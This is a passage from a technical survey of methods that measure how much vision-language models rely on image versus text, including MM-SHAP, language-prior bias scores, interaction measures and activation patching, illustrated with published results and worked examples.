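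The MM-SHAP paper applied its metric to six models on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each picture with a correct caption and one with a wrong phrase, such as a number or an action. For the correct captions, CLIP relied about equally on image and text, with a textual share of 50.7%. LXMERT relied more on the image, with a textual share of 41.9%, while four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text, with shares of 56 to 62%. These results contradicted earlier studies that had found every model relying more on the same modality.

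The ALBEF versions differ only in their final training, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. The version trained to locate described objects in pictures had the lowest textual share (56.0%), and the version trained on question answering had the highest (62.4%). This fits the idea that question answering teaches a model to rely on the wording. However, the question-answering version rejected every caption in VALSE, including the correct ones. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that they can compute a share even for a model that fails the task completely. It is also a reason for caution, because the share doesn't show how large the contributions were. Contributions of 0.006 and 0.004 give the same 60% as contributions of 0.6 and 0.4.

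The textual share also depends heavily on the input. LXMERT's was 35.5% when it judged photographs with their own captions and 62.8% with random captions, so calling it a visual model is right only for some inputs. The share for the ALBEF version trained to retrieve photographs moved the other way, from 63.4% to 54.3%. On question answering, LXMERT's textual share was 51.5%, which isn't far from the result of Gat and colleagues, with whom Parcalabescu and Frank disagree. In Gat and colleagues' test, LXMERT's accuracy fell by 32.5 points with swapped images and 41.6 points with swapped text, so text accounts for 56% of the two drops combined.

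Within VALSE, by contrast, the share was stable. LXMERT's textual share stayed at 46 to 47% between two counting tests, although its accuracy fell from 69% on the first to 43% on the second, which was designed to catch models that prefer small numbers. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that the share measures how a model uses its inputs, regardless of whether it answers correctly. But the share could also be stable because it fails to detect a switch from counting to guessing.

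### Answers of several tokens

When a decoder writes an answer, each input has a separate Shapley value for each output token. To combine them, Parcalabescu and Frank first put the output tokens on a common scale. If $\phi_j^t$ is the Shapley value of input $j$ for output token $t$, and the answer has $T$ tokens, they compute

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \bar r_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t,$$

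and then sum the absolute values of $\bar r_j$ by modality as before. Without the normalisation, the output tokens whose probabilities change most would dominate. With it, every output token has equal weight, so in "The banana is green" the word "is" counts as much as "green". They chose equal weights as a fair default and say they can't certify that it is better than the alternatives.

The textual share can depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after combining the ratios across tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and one image patch has ratios of +0.3 and −0.3 for them, while the text has +0.7 for both. Averaging first cancels the patch's contributions, so the textual share is 100%. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025), which applies the same kind of share to models that take music as input, takes absolute values before summing over output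 tokens. The patch then contributes 0.6 and the text 1.4, so the textual share is 70%. An average also hides any change over the course of an answer, so *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, tracks the balance between modalities as the model generates its output.

The table shows Parcalabescu and Frank's results, in percentages, for four decoders with 7 billion parameters each. They used 100 random examples from each dataset and from each part of VALSE because the calculation is slow. VQA and GQA are datasets of questions about pictures, and the balanced version of GQA has weaker regularities in its language.

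| Model (release) | Accuracy on VQA | Textual share, VQA | Textual share, GQA | Textual share, GQA balanced | Textual share, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA (October 2023) | 72 | 87 | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral (January 2024) | 39 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna (January 2024) | 61 | 89 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (August 2024) | 86 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 87 |

Balancing GQA lowered the models' accuracy by 10 to 23 points but their textual shares by at most 4 points. If the share mainly measured guessing from the question, it would probably have fallen more.

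Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that decoders rely much more on text than encoders do. On VALSE, text's share was 87 to 96% for decoders and 42 to 62% for encoders, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the model, because the task changed too. Encoders scored a single caption, while decoders received a prompt containing both captions, two option letters and a question, and had to reply with a letter. If the experimenter masks the option letters, the model may not reply with a letter. Prompt words like these can therefore have large Shapley values whatever the picture shows.

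These four models are now old. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured nine more recent ones, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, but they replaced the textual share with a score that records direction, so their results don't show whether the shares have changed. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) uses a measure based on information theory and reports nearly equal contributions from image and text for larger models on VQA and GQA. This result differs from the figures above but doesn't refute them, because it comes from different models. The paper also presents the two datasets as balanced tasks for testing whether the measure can detect equal influence, so the near-equal result is weak evidence that the measure is right.

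### How the design shapes the share

Suppose that one word has a Shapley value of +0.4 for an answer, one image patch has +0.2 and another has −0.2, and that these values don't depend on which other players are present. The patches cancel, so removing the whole image leaves the answer's probability unchanged. But their absolute values add 0.4 to the visual total, so the textual share is 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank take absolute values because they want to know whether a token affects the output, in either direction. This is defensible if the patches show a yellow peel and a green stem, since the model then used real evidence for and against the answer. But the share would be the same if the patches showed irrelevant background that disturbed the output. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues object that unsigned scores ignore whether an input moves the output towards the language prior or away from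 it, and later scores keep the sign for this reason.

The textual share also depends on the number of patches. In the same example, if a coarser grid merges the two patches into one player, that player's value is zero and the textual share rises from 50% to 100%, even though the model, question and picture are unchanged.

Absolute values also turn sampling error into apparent contributions. Parcalabescu and Frank expect the errors from sampling so few coalitions to average out over a dataset. Errors in signed values would average out, but errors in absolute values can add up because absolute values are never negative. If 36 patches have true values of zero and each estimate is off by 0.01 in either direction, together they add 0.36 to the visual total. Text tokens have errors too, and if all the errors are of similar size, they pull the text share towards the proportion of players that are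 text, which is about 50% when the experimenter matches the number of patches to the number of text tokens. This effect may explain some of the encoders' apparent balance, but it can't explain the decoders' shares, which are nowhere near 50%.

A longer prompt adds text players. Suppose the image's absolute Shapley values sum to 0.2 and those of the question's words sum to 0.3, so the textual share is 60%. Adding the instruction "Answer with one word" makes the answer much more likely to start with "green" than with "The". If these four words contribute 0.5, the textual share rises to 80%, although the model uses the image exactly as before. Parcalabescu and Frank use more patches for longer prompts, 36 for most of the decoder examples. This balances the number of image and text players but doesn't remove the instruction's contribution.

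Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues remove it by keeping the instruction and the formatting in every coalition. Only the question's tokens and groups of neighbouring image patches are players, and only the probabilities of the permitted answers count. When they varied the number of visual players from 12 to about 71, the ranking of examples by score barely changed (rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991). This is reassuring, but their score averages within each modality instead of summing, and the scores themselves could shift even if the ranking stayed the same. To limit the number of image tokens, they also shrank the pictures for eight of the nine models to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, so the scores for those models describe how they use thumbnails.

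### Frames as players

Pollard and Wray extended the approach to video, where the number of visual players can be much larger. They tested six models on 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. The players are whole frames and whole words, grouped into video, question and answer options. The value function is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct option. They estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 coalitions per question, blacking out omitted frames and replacing omitted words with blank space.

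They report two kinds of share. One divides the sum of absolute values among the three groups, much as MM-SHAP does. The other averages the absolute values over the frames or words in each group, then divides the sum of those averages among the groups. The table gives the results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a dataset of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view.

| Model | Frames | Video's share of the total (%) | Video's share by average (%) | Accuracy (%) | Change without video (points) |
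|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11 | 30 | 56 | −18 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15 | 16 | 72 | −26 |
| LongVA | 128 | 12 | 7 | 48 | −10 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 30 | 14 | 70 | −26 |

Video matters almost three times as much to VideoLLaMA3 as to VideoLLaMA2 when measured by its total share, but less than half as much when measured by its average share. Neither share predicts how much accuracy a model loses without the video. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 both lost 26 points, but video's total share is twice as large for VideoLLaMA3.

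Pollard and Wray conclude that models undervalue frames compared with text. Redundancy could produce the same result, because frames can be nearly identical, while a word such as "not" has no such duplicates. If any one of 100 nearly identical frames is enough to raise the score by 1, symmetry and efficiency give each frame a value of 0.01. The frames' total is still 1, but their average is tiny, however well the model uses the video.

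For the four models in the table, the options accounted for 56 to 75% of the total and the question for 13 to 18%. Hiding the question changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, while hiding the options lowered it by 30 to 58 points. Pollard and Wray infer that the task has partly become matching options to the video, with little need for the question.

Pollard and Wray then added wrong options taken from other questions. As the number of options grew, the options' average contribution fell relative to those of the video and the question. They see adding options as a simple way to make models depend more on the video. With ten extra options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26 without them. On LVBench, a dataset of hour-long videos, the drop shrank from 20 points to 15. The change in relative contributions therefore doesn't reliably indicate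 greater dependence on the video, perhaps because extra words also dilute the options' average.

### What a textual share of 90% means

A model can have a textual share of 90% without guessing any of its answer. For example, a model might be asked the nine-word question "What colour is the ripe banana in the picture?" and give the right answer with certainty when it has all nine words and the patch that shows the fruit, but never otherwise. The nine words and the patch are equally necessary, so by symmetry and efficiency each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Every other patch is a dummy and has a value of zero. The textual share is therefore 90%, even though the model never gives the right answer without the patch that shows the fruit.

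The text has such a large share because the model can't answer correctly without information about what the user is asking. In multiple-choice tasks the options can supply most of that information, as the video results show, but the options are also text. LXMERT answered 31% of VQA questions correctly without the image and 8% without the text. Parcalabescu and Frank remark that this comparison reflects the task more than the model's reliance on either input. The same objection applies to their own measure, because a coalition that lacks the question makes the same deletion on a smaller scale.

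The model from the earlier banana example, which does guess, can have the same text share. Suppose it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.27 when the experimenter masks everything, and that unmasking the whole question adds 0.63 and unmasking the photograph of a yellow banana adds 0.07, whatever the order. The text then accounts for 0.63 of the 0.70 increase, which is again 90%. If the experimenter recolours the banana green, the model that needs all nine words and the patch changes its answer, but the guessing model still answers "yellow".

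## Shapley scores that record direction and interaction

The textual share is 90% both for the model that guesses "yellow" and for the model that needs all nine words and the right patch. This share doesn't show that the text pushes the guessing model towards its language prior, or that the other model gets nothing from the text or the image alone. Newer scores record the direction of each contribution, or keep a separate term for effects that image and text have only together.

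### The pull towards the language prior

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues record direction with a score called Language Prior Bias (LPB). Its value function measures how close a coalition brings the model to the answer it would give from the text alone:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{LM}} \,\|\, p_\varnothing) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{LM}} \,\|\, p_S).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the model's distribution over the permitted answers when it receives only the text, $p_S$ is its distribution when only the players in $S$ are present, and $p_\varnothing$ is its distribution when all players are masked. KL is the same divergence as in Zhang's index. A coalition has a positive value if it moves the model closer to the text-only distribution than the fully masked input does, and a negative value if it moves the model further away. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

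LPB then averages the Shapley values over the question's tokens ($\bar\phi_T$) and over the groups of image patches ($\bar\phi_V$), and combines the two averages:

$$\mathrm{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\bar\phi_V) - \ln 2\big], \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x).$$

A high score means that the text moves the model towards its prior and the image does little to counteract this. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues designed the bracket to be asymmetric, so an image that moves the model away from the prior should lower the score, while an image that agrees with the prior should leave the score roughly unchanged.

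In practice the asymmetry is slight. The bracket differs by 0.009 on average from a hard cut-off at zero, which implies that $\bar\phi_V$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 in at least 90% of examples. In that range the softplus curve is almost straight, so the bracket is close to $-\bar\phi_V/2$ whether $\bar\phi_V$ is positive or negative.

The banana example shows how to read the signs. Suppose the model chooses between "yellow" and "green" and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 from the text alone. Without the text, it has no preference, whether or not it sees the photograph. In the table, the whole text is one player and the whole photograph is another.

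| Case | Probability of "yellow" | Divergence from text-only answer | Value of text | Value of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.97 | 0.05 | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Green banana, model mostly guesses | 0.80 | 0.04 | +0.35 | −0.02 |
| Green banana, model reads the colour | 0.20 | 1.15 | −0.20 | −0.57 |

The text has a negative value when the model reads the colour, even though the text alone leads to "yellow". This is because the model also needs the question to use the photograph, and the Shapley value gives the text half of that joint effect. The yellow photograph also has a negative value, even though it makes the model surer of the answer it would have guessed, because the divergence counts any departure from 0.90, including one towards 0.97.

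A correct answer about the yellow banana also gets a high score. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues accept this and consider LPB meaningful only when the correct answer requires visual information that the question doesn't supply.

The sign of a score can also depend on how tokens are masked, so zero is not a natural boundary between grounded and ungrounded answers. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues mask a token by blocking the model's attention to it. On 100 POPE questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's wrong answers had a mean score of +0.18 with this method and −0.15 when tokens from a black image replaced the masked ones. The ranking of the examples barely changed (rank correlation 0.986), so comparing examples is safer than drawing conclusions from the sign of one score.

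### KernelSHAP and Seq2SHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the Shapley values by regression. Like MM-SHAP, it runs the model on only a sample of coalitions, but it then looks for one number per player such that the numbers of the players present add up, as nearly as possible, to the coalition's value:

$$v(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single player is easiest to see, and forces the numbers to sum to the value of the full input. With the right weights and every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The method is slow because each coalition requires another run of the model. With 1,500 coalitions, it took 23.37 seconds per question for Qwen3-VL-8B.

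Seq2SHAP replaces most of these runs with a small neural network that predicts the Shapley values. To train it, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran the vision-language model on 512 coalitions for each training question and used KernelSHAP's regression to get target values. The network learned to predict these values from the vision-language model's middle-layer activations and the divergence between its full and text-only answers. A new question takes one ordinary run, one text-only run and one pass through the small network, which together take 0.13 seconds.

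The resulting LPB scores had a correlation of 0.989 with KernelSHAP's on 64 questions from POPE, a benchmark absent from the training data, and 0.991 on 84 questions from the main benchmark. These correlations are for the final score, so the values of individual words and patches may be less accurate. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions did slightly better (0.994 and 0.996) and took 3.30 seconds per question. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 questions takes under an hour, so Seq2SHAP is worth training mainly when someone needs scores continually. Seq2SHAP also requires access to the model's activations.

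### Finding errors

The main test in *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images that contradict common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model must judge two statements, one saying that the statue is holding a sword and the other that it is holding a torch. The benchmark attributes a failure to the language prior only if the model has passed three checks. The model must know that the real statue holds a torch, recognise the statue in the altered image, and judge the statements correctly when a written description mentions the sword. The checks make a large difference to the scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B both passed the main test on about 21% of all items, but on items where they had passed the checks, LLaVA's pass rate was 42% and InstructBLIP's was 15%.

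Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used only the final test, which they call VLind-Bench-LP, and gave all nine models the same 842 statements. Some errors may therefore come from failures that the checks would have caught. The last column of the table shows the result of a training experiment relative to ordinary training on the same data.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean LPB, correct answers | Mean LPB, wrong answers | Accuracy gained by training on LPB (points) |
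|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.1 | −0.074 | +0.025 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | −0.062 | +0.041 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 53.9 | −0.314 | −0.060 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.7 | −0.389 | +0.071 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3 | −0.678 | +0.046 | +6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.7 | −0.562 | +0.046 | not trained |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.6 | −0.285 | +0.014 | +3.4 |
| Tarsier-7B | 68.7 | −0.070 | −0.039 | +3.1 |
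| Molmo2-8B | 71.0 | −0.108 | +0.025 | +2.2 |

Every model had a lower mean LPB on its correct answers than on its wrong ones. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between LPB and correctness was −0.568, and accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to 15% in the highest. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher LPB than a random correct one, was 0.835, compared with 0.5 for chance. For Qwen3-VL-8B on more ordinary questions, it was only 0.631 on POPE and 0.640 on the yes-or-no part of VQAv2.

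Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues attribute the weaker results to errors with other causes. Another reason is that VLind-Bench-LP makes the text-only answer wrong by design. With two options, a model that abandons a wrong text-only answer must give the right one, so a measure of distance from the text-only answer is bound to predict correctness. In a further experiment, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues replaced the text-only answer in the value function with the correct answer. This barely changed the AUROC on a small part of VLind-Bench-LP (0.990 against 0.991), while on POPE the version using the correct answer reached 0.957. LPB therefore seems to detect agreement with the prior, which is a good sign of error only where the prior is usually wrong.

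They also warn against ranking models by their mean scores, because the size of the divergences depends on how confident each model is when given only the text. Qwen3-VL-32B and Tarsier-7B, for example, are equally accurate, but their mean scores are −0.371 and −0.060. This also weakens the paper's suggestion, based on their lower scores, that larger Qwen3-VL models are less biased.

### Lowering the score

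LPB is differentiable, so it can also be used as a training objective. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained eight of the models on 6,000 yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, adding LPB to the usual loss. For speed, they treated the text as one player and the image as the other. Accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP was 4.5 points higher on average than after training without the LPB term.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the exception. Its mean LPB fell from −0.03 to −0.52 while its accuracy fell by 0.4 points, so a lower score doesn't guarantee better use of the image. The other models' gains are also ambiguous, because the right answer contradicts common sense for both the sword and torch statements. A model could do well by reversing its text-only answer without looking more carefully. An auditor would need a different measure for a model trained this way.

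The researchers also searched for instructions that lowered LPB without any training. Another language model proposed short prefixes for the question, given only earlier prefixes and their scores. The search corrected 113 of the 374 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, while a fixed neutral prefix corrected 7. But with two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, and the search covered only wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the same procedure would change.

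### What image and text do jointly

In the earlier two-player example, the text alone raises the answer's probability by 0.50 and the image alone by 0.10, while both together raise it by 0.70. The remaining 0.10 is the interaction:

$$v(\{T,I\}) - v(\{T\}) - v(\{I\}) + v(\varnothing) = 0.90 - 0.70 - 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.10.$$

Shapley values give half of the interaction to each input, which is why the text received 0.55 and the image 0.15. In the redundant example, where either input alone was enough for 0.90, the interaction is −0.70. A negative interaction can reveal the overdetermination that removing the image misses. The interaction also distinguishes the two models with a textual share of 90%. It is zero for the guessing model, whose inputs have additive effects, and equals the whole increase for the model that needs both the question and the photograph.

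The interaction depends on the scale, however. The four probabilities in the formula give +0.81 in log-odds and −0.15 in log-probability, so the choice of value function can determine whether image and text appear to reinforce or duplicate each other.

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024) introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It is the interaction's share of the total absolute effect, which in the example is 0.10 out of 0.70, or 14%. They tested it on artificial data in which the label depends on the "exclusive or" of two bits, which is true if exactly one of them is 1. InterSHAP was 99.7% when the bits were in different modalities and 0% when one modality contained both. On data with random labels, a trained network still had a share of 58%, so a large share doesn't mean that the model combines its inputs usefully. The share also omits the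 interaction's sign, and would be 33% for the redundant example.

InterSHAP shares can be very small on real data. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training method designed to make models combine modalities. The method raised InterSHAP from 5.8% to 7.3% on one dataset and from 1.3% to 2.5% on another.

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural reference input than a masked one. Counterfactual modality attribution, its method, searches for a similar image and text that together change the model's answer. It then runs the model on all four combinations of the original and edited image and text, and calculates the image, text and interaction terms in log-odds.

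They tested it on a classifier trained to name the digit in a picture while an unrelated number appeared in the text. The method assigned 88% of the total absolute effect to the image and ranked the image first for all 100 inputs, as did InterSHAP. MM-SHAP assigned 55% to the text and ranked the image first for only 28% of the inputs. When the classifier's task was to name the number in the text, MM-SHAP ranked the text first for 97% of the inputs. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that MM-SHAP can give the text a share above one half even when the output depends almost entirely on the image.

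If the search changes the answer by editing only the image, the text and interaction terms are zero by construction, even if a different text would also have changed the answer. The method needs the probabilities of the answer options but not access to the model's internals. Hasić and colleagues applied it through a commercial interface to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases. The image's share fell from 42% for the cases with the shortest descriptions to 16% for those with the longest, and the interaction accounted for 28 to 38%. Finding the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input in their experiments, so the method is better suited to occasional audits than to checking answers as a model gives them.

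### Pairs of words and patches

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction for every pair of one word and one image patch, averaged over random coalitions of the other players. This can show whether the word "banana" worked together with the fruit or with the leaves, which a single interaction term can't. A positive value means the word and patch contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they conflict or are redundant.

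In one example, a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", and negative interactions outweighed positive ones. In another, it wrongly called a white bottle top orange, and 62% of the total interaction strength was positive, partly because of colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Positive interactions alone therefore do not indicate correct grounding, because their location also matters. Averages over whole datasets are less informative, since the positive share was 51.5% on VQAv2 and 51.7% on a set of medical questions, close to the 50% that symmetric random error would produce.

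The method is slow because it needs separate runs for each pair. With 128 coalitions, it took 70 seconds per question on a laptop for ViLT, a small model that divides each picture into 49 patches.

### Interactions across a whole dataset

Some methods ask how much a model's performance on a dataset depends on combining image and text. Empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), which Hessel and Lee introduced in 2020, removes the interactions from a model's predictions and measures accuracy again. For text $t_i$ and image $v_i$, it replaces the model's score $f(t_i, v_i)$ with

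$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k f(t_i, v_k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k f(t_k, v_i) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} f(t_k, v_l).$$

The first term is the text's average score over all $n$ images, the second is the image's average over all texts, and the third is the overall average. *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-modal Interactions?* reports that accuracy often fell little or not at all on seven classification tasks. A model can therefore use both inputs and still gain almost no accuracy from combining them. EMAP detects only interactions that affect accuracy, so it detected almost none in the network that Wenderoth and colleagues trained on random labels.

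Partial information decomposition divides the information that image and text together carry about the model's answer into four parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes it as

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S,$$

where $R$ is information that either input supplies, $U_V$ and $U_L$ are information that only the image or only the text supplies, and $S$, the synergy, is available only from both together. What the image adds once the question is known is $U_V + S$.

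Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, estimated the four parts for 26 models on four multiple-choice datasets. $U_V$ was consistently small, as one would expect if an image without a question rarely favours one option. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on the general benchmark MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. The correlation was only 0.40 on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where models relied more on knowledge from text. Xiu and colleagues caution that these are associations, not causal effects. The estimates also describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so they can't identify which of its answers depended on the image.

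## Tracing the image's effect through the model with mediation analysis

Total effects and Shapley values relate a model's inputs to its output. Mediation analysis measures how much of the image's effect on the output passes through a chosen part of the network, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains mediation with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease, so aspirin is a mediator of the drug's effect. The indirect effect is the change in the disease when a patient does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. The direct effect is the change in the disease when a patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it.

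For a vision-language model, the image $v$ plays the part of the drug, the reference input $v_0$ stands for its absence, and the mediator is a component of the network. Let $Y(v, z)$ be the score of an answer when the model receives $v$ and the component has the activation $z$. Let $z_v$ and $z_{v_0}$ be the component's activations under the image and the reference input. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(v, z_v) - Y(v_0, z_{v_0}),$$
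$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(v_0, z_v) - Y(v_0, z_{v_0}), \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y(v, z_{v_0}) - Y(v_0, z_{v_0}).$$

The direct effect (DE) and the indirect effect (IE) need not add up to the total effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing, both effects are zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

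An experimenter can run a model on the same input with and without an intervention, a comparison doctors can't make with a single patient's treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made such comparisons to study gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the probability of "he" relative to "she" from a ratio of 0.14 to 13.1. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised the researchers because the network is nonlinear.

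### Three runs of the model

Activation patching estimates an indirect effect by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs. For example, the image might show a green banana and the reference input a yellow one, with the score being the logit of "green" minus the logit of "yellow".

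1. In the clean run, the model receives the green banana and the experimenter saves its activations. The score is +4.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the yellow banana. The score is −1.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the yellow banana again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. The score is +2.

The total effect is 4 − (−1) = 5 and the component's indirect effect is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the mediated fraction is 3/5 = 0.6.

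A fourth run measures the direct effect by giving the model the green banana while keeping the component's activation from the yellow one. If the score is +3.5, the direct effect is 4.5, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 7.5 instead of the total effect of 5. Restoring the component recovers 60% of the total effect, but disrupting it removes only 10%. This could happen if another component carries the same information.

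The fraction also depends on the scale. If "green" and "yellow" are the only possible answers, the three scores correspond to probabilities of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.88 for "green", and the fraction becomes 0.86. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences because the components' contributions to them roughly add up, whereas the same contribution can change a probability by a little or a lot. They also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In this example, damage that made the two words equally likely would give a score of 0 and a fraction of 0.2.

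The fraction becomes unstable when its denominator, the total effect, is close to zero. Suppose the clean score is +2.1 and the corrupted score is +2.0. A patch that raises the score by 0.3 then has a fraction of 3, and one that lowers it by 0.3 has a fraction of −3. Such cases are common when the language prior already favours the right answer. Averaging the fraction of 3 with the earlier 0.6 gives 1.8, while dividing the summed indirect effects by the summed total effects gives a more sensible 0.65.

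*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by using only pairs of pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly, and by clipping scores to between 0 and 1. Clipping makes averages more stable but hides any component that works against the answer.

### Choosing the corrupted input

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) corrupt the visual input by adding random noise to every image token. The noise has three times the tokens' standard deviation and reduced accuracy to about chance in all five models they studied. This method works with any image but can produce activations unlike those in ordinary use.

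Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words in language models. When GPT-2 XL completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the peak effect in its early-to-middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a different landmark. In another task, noise made one attention head look harmful although it normally helps. (Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens.)

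Using another image avoids unnatural activations, but patching can then find only components whose activations differ between the two runs. Comparing a green banana with a yellow one can locate the components that carry the colour, but not those that recognise the fruit, because both photographs show a banana.

Removing one object is more selective than using noise. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) use inpainting to replace an object with plausible background. They keep an image only if the model detects the object in the original and not in the edited version. This avoids small total effects, but it also excludes images in which the model still reports the object by inferring it from its surroundings, and those are the cases in which grounding is most in doubt.

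### Restoring a component or disrupting it

As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring back the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If the answer requires both components A and B, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, but disrupting only one has no effect. This second case has the same structure as the example in which Suzy and Billy both hit the bottle.

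When the output doesn't change, *PatchLens* (2026) concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The circuit that needs both A and B is a counterexample, because each component carries relevant information but neither can restore the answer alone.

Some networks also have backup components that become more active when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so disruption would reveal only about 30% of the component's normal effect. Restoration can instead overstate a component's importance. Restoring the last token's state after the final layer always recovers the answer completely, because that state already contains the result of everything before it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that patching a single direction within a component can change the output as expected even if the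 model doesn't use that direction to represent the concept.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Salazar and colleagues used patching to study how visual information reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The information can move there directly from the image tokens, or it can move first to the question's tokens and then to the last token.

They used natural pictures, mostly photographs, and drawings of coloured shapes for three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (relations), and saying where a single object is in the picture (localization). They paired each picture with another that called for a different answer to the same question, for example by moving a shape or mirroring a photograph. They then gave the model one picture but replaced the activations of the question's tokens, at every layer,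 with those from the other picture. If the model's answer fits the other picture, the information behind it must have come through the question's tokens.

The table shows the percentage of such answers for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The remaining answers followed the image tokens.

| Task | Pictures | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
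| Relations | Drawings | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100 |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization | Drawings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

The image's effect took the direct route for recognition but mostly went through the question's tokens for relations. When the researchers patched the 4B model one layer at a time on relations, the image tokens affected the answer only until the middle layers, where the information moved to the question's tokens. Patching only the image tokens in late layers would therefore show no effect, even for an answer that depended entirely on the picture.

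Localization used the direct route for drawings and the question's tokens for natural pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded scene the model may have to find the object before it can say where it is. When the prompt listed the permitted answers, recognition shifted towards the question's tokens, but rewording the question didn't change the main route for any task.

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with somewhat weaker effects from the question's tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the question's tokens for localization even with drawings, though the evidence for this model is less clear. The model answered only 28.5% of the relation questions about drawings correctly, close to the 25% expected by chance, which means few pairs can have met the requirement that both answers be right. Its recognition of shapes also fell to chance when the researchers cut the attention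 links from image tokens to question tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a purely direct route.

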